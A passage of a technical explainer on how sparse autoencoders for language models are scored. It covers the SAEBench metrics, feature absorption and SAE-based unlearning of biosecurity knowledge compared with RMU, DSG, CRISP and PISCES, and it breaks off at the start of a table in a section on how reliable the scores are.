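Gulko and colleagues validated the score by comparing it with SAEBench's autointerp scores for 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the rank correlation was 0.55. They then tried different weights for the term and chose 0.25, which raised the correlation to 0.71. The higher figure is therefore partly a result of tuning and would need confirmation on SAEs not used to choose the weight. Agreement with autointerp also doesn't show that CE-Bench avoids autointerp's weaknesses. Gulko and colleagues caution that the stories may favour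 patterns typical of GPT-4's writing and cover few kinds of text. They suggest using CE-Bench as a quick filter while developing an SAE and reporting several metrics in the final evaluation.

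## Scoring a sparse autoencoder with labelled concepts

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents with clear descriptions, yet have no latent for the concept a researcher wants to study. To test for this, researchers need labelled data, such as biographies marked with each person's profession. Most of SAEBench, the suite from Karvonen and colleagues, works this way. Three of its eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability and a test of how well an SAE can be used for unlearning. The other five check how an SAE handles concepts chosen in advance:

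| Test | Labelled concepts | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Properties of a text, such as its language or topic | One latent, or a few, can detect the property |
| Feature absorption | The first letter of a word | The main latents for a letter respond to every word that starts with it |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Changing latents alters one fact and leaves the others alone |
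| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Pairs of properties, such as profession and gender | Removing the gender latents makes a biased classifier rely on profession |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Five professions and five product categories | Removing the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class |

To compare designs, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and cover seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, while p-annealing SAEs gradually change the sparsity penalty during training. Every SAE for a given model trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in score.

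Running all eight metrics on an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, plus about two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for other SAEs. The software is still changing, but its PyPI download page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, points to a frozen version that reproduces the paper's results.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. If the concept is "written in French", the tester:

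1. Runs labelled texts through the model and the SAE, and averages each latent's activation over the tokens in each text.
2. Compares each latent's average on French texts with its average on other texts, and keeps the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Trains a logistic regression probe on those k latents alone, using 4,000 texts.
4. Measures the probe's accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

A latent that averages 1.2 on French texts and 0.1 on others has a difference of 1.1. The tester would choose it over a latent that averages 3.0 and 2.8, which is more active but hardly distinguishes French texts from others.

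SAEBench sets k to 1, 2 and 5. With k = 1, a high score means that a single latent tracks the concept, which is most convenient for a person inspecting the SAE. A low score doesn't always indicate a flaw in the SAE, because the model itself may spread a concept over several directions. The 35 classification tasks come from five datasets and cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For the programming language tasks, SAEBench drops the first 150 characters of each file because a licence notice there could reveal the language.

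Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAEs with a probe trained on single entries of the model's activation vector. This baseline had an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE did significantly better. But the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, so the test doesn't distinguish well between SAE designs. Gao and colleagues had already found that a similar metric, which used 61 datasets, was noisy. Chanin describes a later addition to SAEBench that uses 113 datasets and tunes the probe more carefully.

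Averaging a latent's activations over a whole text also hides the tokens on which it doesn't fire. A latent that fires on only half the tokens in French texts could still separate French texts from English ones almost perfectly, but someone who used it to find every French word would miss many.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found gaps of this kind that result from how SAEs are trained. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, and looked for latents that track the first letter of a token. In one SAE, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as a classifier for such tokens is 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

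The team then asked the model for the first letter of "short" while setting individual latents to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of latent 1085's direction along a "starts with S" probe. So latent 1085 carries information about the first letter as well as the word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

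The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and suppose that the activation for "short" is s + t. With one latent for each direction, both fire with an activation of 1, so L0 is 2 and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, it can produce s + t alone with an activation of √2, so L0 is 1 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the second, in which the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". The penalty encourages absorption in the same way whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

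Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause using synthetic data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the general feature into the specific latent, as in the "short" example.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept in a recognisable way. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and a small l. A researcher can find both and use them together, so splitting does less harm than a latent with arbitrary exceptions. SAEBench's absorption test therefore allows a letter to have more than one main latent. For each letter, the tester:

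1. Trains a probe on the model's own activations to detect the letter. The probe's direction, p, serves as the true direction of the feature.
2. Uses sparse probing to find the best latent for the letter, and adds further latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Takes each test token that the probe classifies correctly and works out how much every latent adds along p. For a latent with activation a and decoder direction d, this is a · (d · p).
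4. Gives the token a score of 0 if the main latents account for everything the activation has along p, and otherwise calculates:

absorption score = A / (A + M)

M is the main latents' total contribution along p, and A is the total from all other latents that contribute positively. The final score is 1 minus the average over all these tokens, so higher is better.

Suppose there are ten test tokens that start with S. The main latents fully cover eight of them, so those tokens score 0. On "short" the main latents contribute nothing and another latent contributes 4, so the score is 4/(4 + 0) = 1. On the last token the main latents contribute 3 and another latent contributes 1, so the score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The average is 0.125, and the tester reports 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

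The original measure counted a token as absorption only if the main latents didn't fire at all and setting one other latent to zero had a much larger effect than doing so for any of the rest. Chanin and colleagues thought it probably underestimated absorption, since it missed cases where the main latents fired weakly or several latents absorbed the feature together. It also didn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. SAEBench's formula avoids both problems.

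The absorption score may instead overcount. In the SAEBench beta of December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as absorbing only if it was sufficiently similar to the probe direction p and accounted for at least 40% of the activation's projection onto p. The settings in the final paper remove both thresholds, so twenty unrelated latents that each happen to add 0.05 along p would contribute a total of 1. If the main latents contribute the other 3 of a total of 4, the token scores 0.25, the same as if one latent had absorbed a quarter of the feature. Absorption scores from the beta and the final version therefore aren't comparable.

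First letters are convenient labels because they are unambiguous, but they cover only one kind of hierarchy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the first-letter test and extends it to families of related concepts.

### Changing one fact about a city

A latent can track a concept without affecting how the model uses it. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests this effect directly. The aim is to replace one fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo in the model's processing, without changing the others. If the country is changed successfully, the model will complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still say that people in Paris speak French.

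The tester runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE and copies some of Tokyo's latent values over those of Paris. The SAE's decoder turns the altered latents back into an activation, and the model continues from there. To decide which latents to copy, the tester trains a mask that switches each latent on or off, using 7,000 examples. Half of them reward changing the chosen attribute, and half reward leaving others unchanged. Another 3,000 examples provide the score:

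RAVEL score = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Cause is the rate at which the chosen attribute changes as intended, and Isolation is the rate at which the other attributes stay the same. If the country changes in 70% of cases and the other attributes stay the same in 90%, the score is 0.80. SAEBench uses three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, because the test can't work on facts the model gets wrong.

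Most of the useful range of the average score lies between about 0.5 and 0.87. A mask that copies nothing would score 0 for Cause and close to 1 for Isolation, which averages to about 0.5, and a mask that copies every latent could also score about 0.5 because it changes everything. At the upper end, Karvonen and colleagues give a skyline of 0.87, from a supervised method that can learn its own directions instead of choosing among an SAE's latents. Papers should report Cause and Isolation separately as well as their average.

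### Removing a bias from a classifier

An intervention in RAVEL can succeed by changing a few important latents, even if others also carry the concept. SCR and TPP use ablation to check whether a small set of latents holds the whole concept. If the set leaves out an important latent, the concept will still affect the result after the tester sets the chosen latents to zero.

SCR is based on SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated this method. One version of the test uses biographies of professors and nurses. The tester first trains a classifier to predict profession from a biased set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to use gender too. The tester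 can detect this with a balanced set, which has men and women in both professions, because a classifier that used only gender would get half of it right.

To find the gender latents, the tester trains a separate probe for gender and gives each latent an attribution score:

attribution = (d · P) × (average activation on one gender − average activation on the other)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and P is the probe's weight vector. Suppose a latent has d · P of 0.5, and its activation averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.4 on those of men. Its attribution is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Another latent with d · P of 0.6 and averages of 3.0 and 2.9 has an attribution of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Its decoder direction points more towards gender, but it fires almost equally for both groups, so it gives the classifier little information about gender.

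The tester sets the latents with the largest attributions, positive or negative, to zero and measures the biased classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced set. The score is:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (skyline accuracy − accuracy before)

The skyline is a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier's accuracy is 0.60 before ablation and 0.75 after, and the skyline's accuracy is 0.95, then SCR is 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, meaning that ablation closed 43% of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the skyline. The score is negative if ablation makes the classifier less accurate, which can happen when the chosen latents also carry information about profession.

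Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable between tasks of different difficulty, but it also makes the score unstable when the gap is small. With the numbers above, one percentage point of accuracy changes SCR by about 0.03. If the biased classifier had started at 0.90, one point would change SCR by 0.20. SAEBench averages over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the bias, and four are pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the bias.

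Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to SHIFT, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which latents were relevant. This filter hardly changed the comparison between SAEs. Scores with and without it correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. SAEBench leaves out the judge, which makes the test faster and cheaper, but then nobody checks whether a person would recognise the chosen latents as being about gender.

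### Harming one class and sparing the others

SCR needs a dataset with two properties that can be made to occur together, and few datasets have them. TPP works with any text dataset that has several classes. SAEBench uses biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and reviews from five product categories.

The tester trains a separate probe to detect each class. For each class in turn, the tester sets the latents with the highest attributions for that class to zero and measures the accuracy of all the probes again. If the attorney latents carry only the concept of an attorney, the attorney probe should get much worse and the others should stay as they were:

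TPP = average accuracy drop for the intended class − average accuracy drop for the other classes

If the intended probes lose 0.30 on average and the others lose 0.05, TPP is 0.25.

The formula in the SAEBench paper gives the opposite sign. It subtracts the accuracy before ablation from the accuracy after, so a drop of 0.30 counts as −0.30. The example then becomes −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25, and a better SAE would score lower, although SAEBench describes a high score as good. The formula in the 2024 paper has the same problem, but uses maximums instead of averages.

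A results file on Hugging Face shows that the software uses the sensible version, which subtracts the unintended drop from the intended drop. The file covers a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. With 20 latents set to zero, the intended drop is 0.325, the unintended drop is 0.107 and the total is 0.218.

The same file shows how much the score depends on the number of latents the tester removes:

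| Latents set to zero | Professions: intended drop | Professions: other drop | Professions: TPP | Reviews: intended drop | Reviews: other drop | Reviews: TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

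For professions, the intended drop soon levels off at 0.46, probably because the probes are then close to guessing. Removing more latents mostly damages the other probes, so the score falls. For product categories, removing 20 latents is not enough to remove the concept, but hundreds can be removed with little harm to the other classes. The two datasets have fairly similar scores at 20 latents, but the profession latents overlap, while the latents chosen for product categories hold only part of each concept. Reporting both drops shows this difference.

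Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20 latents because a person could inspect that many by hand. They found that differences between architectures stayed much the same from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. In the 2024 paper, they call the best number an open problem, since nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept.

TPP scores also can't be compared between language models. SAEs for a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model, although the trained model's SAEs were clearly better on sparse probing and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues point out that probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy aren't comparable.

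### Which designs score best

Among SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on the tests that use labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues report that, in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. Their lead on sparse probing is doubtful, since the project page describes them as only "near best" there, and ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores with a single latent. Their lead was much clearer on absorption and SCR, where they beat other designs by 30% to 40%.

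Matryoshka SAEs did best on most of the other tests but reconstructed slightly worse than several other designs. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. A researcher who compared only loss recovered would have rejected Matryoshka. The two kinds of score also rank p-annealing and Gated SAEs in opposite orders, since p-annealing had less absorption but lower loss recovered.

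The Matryoshka result makes sense because each nested group of latents has to reconstruct the input on its own. If a general latent such as "starts with S" didn't fire on "short" because a specialised latent in a later group covered that word, the reconstruction error of the general latent's own group would increase.

The result doesn't support a general ranking. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage above an L0 of 200, and their gains were smaller or absent in smaller dictionaries. SCR and TPP, which account for two of the five wins, also failed several checks in Chanin's later audit. The absorption and RAVEL results don't depend on those two metrics.

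The other newer designs were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench, although their designers had mainly tried to improve reconstruction. ReLU SAEs were the weakest on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP as well as on loss recovered. In the beta version, ReLU SAEs had shown less absorption than other designs, but they showed the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which would mean that poor training can make a baseline look better on some metrics.

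### Larger dictionaries and different levels of sparsity

A larger dictionary generally improves loss recovered and automated interpretability. But when Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR also fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents and include some for the larger Gemma-2-9B, wider ones also reconstructed better and had clearer descriptions, but scored worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

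Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs score worse because of feature splitting. If a large SAE has 60 narrow latents for gender where a small one had 15, removing 20 latents no longer removes the concept. They also tested whether the scores fall simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, and most designs still did worse with the larger dictionary. ReLU SAEs were an exception, with SCR scores that improved as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents but remained the lowest of all. Every SAE trained on the same amount of text, so the largest ones may have needed more training to do as well.

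The best L0 depends on the task:

- A low L0 often gives latents that are easier to describe.
- A moderate L0 tends to suit sparse probing and SCR.
- A high L0 gives better reconstruction, higher RAVEL and TPP scores, and less absorption.

Scores on RAVEL and TPP were highest at an L0 above 400, well above the 20 to 200 that researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. But SCR, which works much like TPP, didn't show the same pattern. Reconstruction error may be part of the reason for RAVEL's result. In SCR and TPP, the tester adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so that nothing else in the activation changes. RAVEL omits this step because it lowered the scores, so poor reconstruction may itself disturb the model's answers.

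Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise for someone who needs one SAE for many purposes. Chanin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in first-letter latents. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents fired mostly on the right tokens but missed many of them. With a high L0, they fired on more of the right tokens but also on wrong ones. No SAE in the study matched an ordinary probe on the model's activations.

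### What the labels leave out

The tests cover only concepts with reliable labels. SCR uses eight pairs of classes, so removing 20 latents for each pair examines at most 160 latents, or about 0.25% of an SAE with 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that having so few concepts makes some of the scores noisy, and that the tests do not directly evaluate most of an SAE's latents.

The labels also reflect concepts that people find natural. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues caution that a model may not represent the world in terms of these concepts. A low score could mean either that the SAE missed a concept or that the model never had a clean direction for it.

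Reconstruction followed the same trends on Pythia-160M as on the larger Gemma-2-2B, but the tests with labelled concepts gave quite different patterns, and the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think that the small model represents spelling, professions and demographics too weakly for the tests to work. This is plausible, but the advantage might also depend on something else about Gemma. Telling these explanations apart would require the same comparison on more models of different sizes, and the full set of architectures is available for only these two.

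SAEBench also does not combine its eight metrics into one score. The metrics have different scales and different amounts of noise, and people want different things from an SAE, so any weights would be arbitrary. Enough weight on reconstruction would put BatchTopK first at a low L0, while enough weight on absorption and SCR would put Matryoshka first.

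## Unlearning as a test of sparse autoencoders

One of SAEBench's eight metrics uses an SAE to remove knowledge from a model. If the SAE has separated the model's concepts well, a few latents should hold a body of knowledge such as virology, and suppressing them should stop the model from answering virology questions while changing little else. If the SAE mixes concepts, suppressing latents would leave much of the model's virology knowledge in place or damage its knowledge of other subjects. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) introduced the method, but its results cast doubt on this reasoning.

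### Pushing latents below zero

Farrell and colleagues used two small chat models, Gemma-2B-it and Gemma-2-2B-it, and WMDP-bio, the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP. To make sure a model knew an answer before they tried to remove it, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma-2B-it.

One case study used a latent that fires on text about natural selection and mutation, and a question that activates it, about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right option a probability above 0.99. Clamping the latent instead replaces its activation with a fixed negative value wherever it fires. The probability of the right option began to fall at a clamp value of about −10, and by −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability of more than 0.99.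 Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop at any clamp value down to −30.

Clamping a latent to a negative value does much more than remove its contribution. If the latent's activation is 3, setting it to zero subtracts 3 times its direction from the model's activation, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 23 times its direction. If the latent alone had held the fact, setting it to zero should have been enough. Other latents may also have carried the fact, or it may have been in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that steering a few key latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, which is why their SCR and TPP tests set latents to zero.

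Farrell and colleagues also checked whether any large disturbance would work as well. They intervened when the biology latents activated, but clamped randomly chosen latents instead. This removed far less knowledge from Gemma-2-2B-it, so the directions of the biology latents mattered in that model. Clamping random latents worked just as well on Gemma-2B-it, which suggests that its biology latents served mainly to detect the subject.

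Farrell and colleagues then suppressed 10 to 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B-it and compared the results with RMU. Both methods reached similar accuracy on WMDP-bio. The SAE method lowered MMLU accuracy more but raised loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change in either SAE training or the intervention to succeed.

Passing their filter is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. For 39 of the 172 questions, Gemma-2B-it picked the right option under every ordering even when shown only the options. In WMDP-bio as a whole, the longest option is correct 42% of the time. Some correct answers may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice exams rather than knowledge of biology.

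### How SAEBench computes the score

SAEBench turns this method into a score for each SAE. The tester:

1. Measures how often each latent fires on WMDP's biology texts and on Wikipedia text, using 1,024 sequences of each.
2. Discards latents that fire on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, either 0.1% or 1%.
3. Keeps the 10 or 20 remaining latents that fire most often on the biology texts.
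4. Clamps them to −25, −50, −100 or −200 whenever they fire.
5. Measures accuracy on WMDP-bio and on four MMLU subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging.

The tester counts only questions that the base model answers correctly under every ordering. The choices in steps 2 to 4 give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings. The tester then takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. Karvonen and colleagues describe higher scores as better, so the published score is presumably 1 minus this accuracy. An SAE that lowers WMDP-bio accuracy to 0.70 would then score 0.30.

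Trying several settings is reasonable because SAEs differ in how strongly and how often their latents fire, so a single clamp value would favour whichever SAE it suited. But taking the best result makes every SAE look better than it would at a setting fixed in advance, by an amount that can differ between SAEs. Suppose chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest, and therefore best, of 16 independent results will be about 3.5 points below their average, and the lowest of four about 2 points below. An SAE with 16 settings above the MMLU floor would then beat an equally good one with four by about 1.5 points. The real settings share questions and latents, so the effect is probably smaller.

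The floor can matter more, because one MMLU question can rule out an SAE's strongest setting. If 300 questions pass the filter, as they did for Farrell and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B-it, two wrong answers leave an accuracy of 0.993, and a third lowers it to exactly 0.99, which is no longer above the floor. If the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio is 0.50 at the strongest setting and 0.80 at the next strongest, ruling out the strongest lowers the SAE's score from 0.50 to 0.20.

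The tester also chooses the setting using the same questions that produce the score. Publishing all 16 results would show how much the score depends on a single setting. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines models after unlearning, states that its confidence intervals don't adjust for model selection. Confidence intervals around SAEBench's best result would need the same caveat.

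### What SAEBench found

The score depends heavily on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Earlier layers scored best, while the latest layer tested in each model (19 in the 2B model and 31 in the 9B model) scored near zero at every dictionary size. One possible reason is that the model has already used its biology knowledge to determine an answer by the late layers, so suppressing biology latents there has little effect. Activations also tend to be larger in later layers, so a clamp of −200 may be too weak there. A score near zero at layer 19 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE lacks good biology latents.

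The test also barely separates SAE designs. ReLU SAEs, the weakest design on five of the other metrics, were comparable to the rest on unlearning. This may mean that disentanglement matters little for this task, or that the test is too coarse to detect its effect. The comparison also used layer 12, while Farrell and colleagues got their main results at layer 3, so the designs might have differed more at a better layer.

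All these scores come from one set of questions, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using larger models or writing datasets better matched to what small models know. Chanin's audit of SAEBench leaves out the unlearning metric because it needs chat models, so the audit doesn't estimate the metric's noise.

### Clamping only when the prompt calls for it

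Later researchers got much better results by changing the intervention. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which decides for each prompt whether to intervene at all. DSG picks latents whose squared activations are much larger on forget text than on ordinary text. It then calculates the share of the prompt's tokens on which at least one of them fires:

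ρ = (number of tokens that activate a chosen latent) / (number of tokens in the prompt)

DSG clamps the chosen latents on every token if ρ is above a threshold, and otherwise changes nothing. For WMDP, the threshold is the value of ρ that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. If that value is 0.2, DSG clamps the latents for a 40-token prompt in which 12 tokens count toward ρ (ρ = 0.3), but not for one in which four do (ρ = 0.1).

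Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on Gemma-2-2B-it with SAEBench's question filter, which left 522 WMDP-bio questions and 305 MMLU questions. For each method, they report the setting with the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy:

| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.00 | 100.00 | 7.36 |
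| Gradient ascent | 99.44 | 99.35 | 7.44 |
| NPO | 97.95 | 99.35 | 7.29 |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.22 | 99.03 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 | 7.21 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 | 7.78 |

DSG brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. But the strict floor on MMLU accuracy greatly affects the other methods. Gradient ascent and NPO seem to have removed almost nothing, because any setting that removed more would have lowered MMLU accuracy too much. All of the MMLU loss for DSG and the older SAE method was on human aging, arguably the subject closest to biology.

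The experiments that varied one part of the method at a time are the most useful for judging SAEBench. Choosing latents by squared activation instead of by how often they fire lowered WMDP-bio accuracy by 8% on average at the same clamp strength. Clamping on every prompt removed the knowledge at strengths above 100 but lowered MMLU accuracy, while clamping only on prompts above the threshold kept MMLU accuracy above 99%. An SAE can therefore do badly on SAEBench because of how the tester picks latents or when the clamp applies, even if its latents would work with a better method.

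DSG's success doesn't show that the chosen latents hold the knowledge either. They also act as a detector, and a detector followed by a strong enough disturbance could get the same score. Repeating the random-latent control with DSG would help separate the two explanations. Prompts that mix a virology question with a harmless one would be another hard test, because DSG clamps on every token once a prompt crosses the threshold.

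DSG also works on topics other than hazardous biology. On the news part of MUSE, it cut the score for knowledge of the forget texts from 29.51 to 0.44, while the retain score fell from 26.78 to 25.65. The score for word-for-word recall fell much less, from 21.15 to 11.80.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested relearning by training models on the WMDP-bio test questions for ten passes. Accuracy rose quickly with RMU alone and slowly with DSG alone, but stayed near 25% with both. The tests apply only if the provider keeps DSG running and attackers can't access the weights. They measure whether the guardrail still works after fine-tuning, but can't show that the knowledge is gone, because DSG suppresses it at run time and leaves it in the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the SAE.

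### Writing the change into the weights

Two methods use SAEs to change a model permanently. CRISP (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) finds latents that activate more often and more strongly on unwanted text than on related harmless text. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress those latents on the unwanted text while preserving its original activations on the harmless text. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

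Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat an unwanted subject like a harmless one. They tried 200 settings per method and chose among them using separate validation questions, which is safer than SAEBench's procedure. In the biosecurity test on Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered WMDP accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 34.5% and ordinary biology accuracy to 67.8%.

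Their overall score is the harmonic mean of five parts: forgetting, related knowledge, MMLU, fluency and whether the text stays on the subject.

| Test | Original model | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 54.4 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 61.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 52.6 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

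CRISP scored higher than ELM and RMU every time, but it exceeded the original model's score by at most 3.5 points and once fell below it. ELM and RMU always scored below the original model. The original model gets so much credit for fluency and retained knowledge that removing most of the hazardous knowledge hardly improves the score.

RMU also looks much stronger here than in the DSG comparison. It lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.8%, close to guessing, but also lowered its MMLU accuracy from 46.3% to 42.8%. The models and question sets differ between the two comparisons, but a drop this large shows how a 99% floor could rule out RMU's stronger settings. Anyone claiming that an SAE method beats RMU therefore needs to specify how much utility loss the comparison allowed.

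*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, which edits weights in the MLP layers without fine-tuning. Earlier research had linked these layers to factual recall. The method finds latents whose directions favour words about a concept such as Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. PISCES then passes the layers' weight vectors through the SAE, sets the chosen latents to negative values in the vectors that activate them strongly, and writes the results back into the model.

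On Gemma-2-2B-it, accuracy on open questions about the erased concepts fell to 14.3% of its original level with PISCES, against 15.0% with ELM and 21.8% with RMU. The difference from ELM is well within the reported error of more than four points. PISCES was clearly better than ELM at preserving accuracy on similar subjects, keeping 84.1% of the original level against 53.9%, while RMU kept 77.2%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report 28% to 38% greater robustness to relearning than the best earlier methods.

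A later paper, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which shares two researchers with PISCES, reports less favourable results. It tested RMU, CRISP and PISCES on 18 concepts, using multiple-choice and open questions. After unlearning with CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 4.8% on open questions about the erased concepts but 36.9% on multiple-choice ones, so it could still recognise some answers it no longer produced. It scored 43.4% on open questions about similar subjects, compared with 75.9% for a control that only added noise to a few token embeddings. Some of CRISP's apparent forgetting was therefore probably wider damage to the model.

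After earlier methods had erased a concept from Llama, brief training on paragraphs about that concept brought the model's accuracy back to 70% to 76%. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these methods missed knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They built EMBER to edit these vectors, using a factorisation method because they found SAEs unsuitable for embeddings. Combining EMBER with a similar factorisation edit of the MLP layers limited the recovered accuracy to 35%.

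There is no retrained model for comparison, so some of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. Editing the embeddings may also make relearning harder in itself. But the large difference is evidence that the earlier edits left useful traces elsewhere in the model. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to PISCES in *FIT to Forget*, arguing that edits confined to a small part of a model can leave knowledge outside it. Even if an SAE trained on one layer described that layer perfectly, it could still give a tester no way to access what the model stores in other layers.

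## How reliable the autoencoder scores are

SAEBench can show which SAE design is better only if its scores are repeatable and better SAEs score higher. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its tests: sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. He repeated each test on an unchanged SAE, tracked other SAEs' scores during training, and checked some tests on synthetic data with known features. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, which set chosen latents to zero and measure the effect on probes.

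The sae-probes test did best. It is the newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets, and is based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. It sets the penalty on large probe weights by cross-validation, which means testing different penalties on held-out parts of the training data.

### How much a score varies between runs

Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and is for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Any variation therefore came from the test itself, for instance from its random choice of latents to describe.

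| Test | Average | Standard deviation | Relative to the average | Smallest reliable difference |
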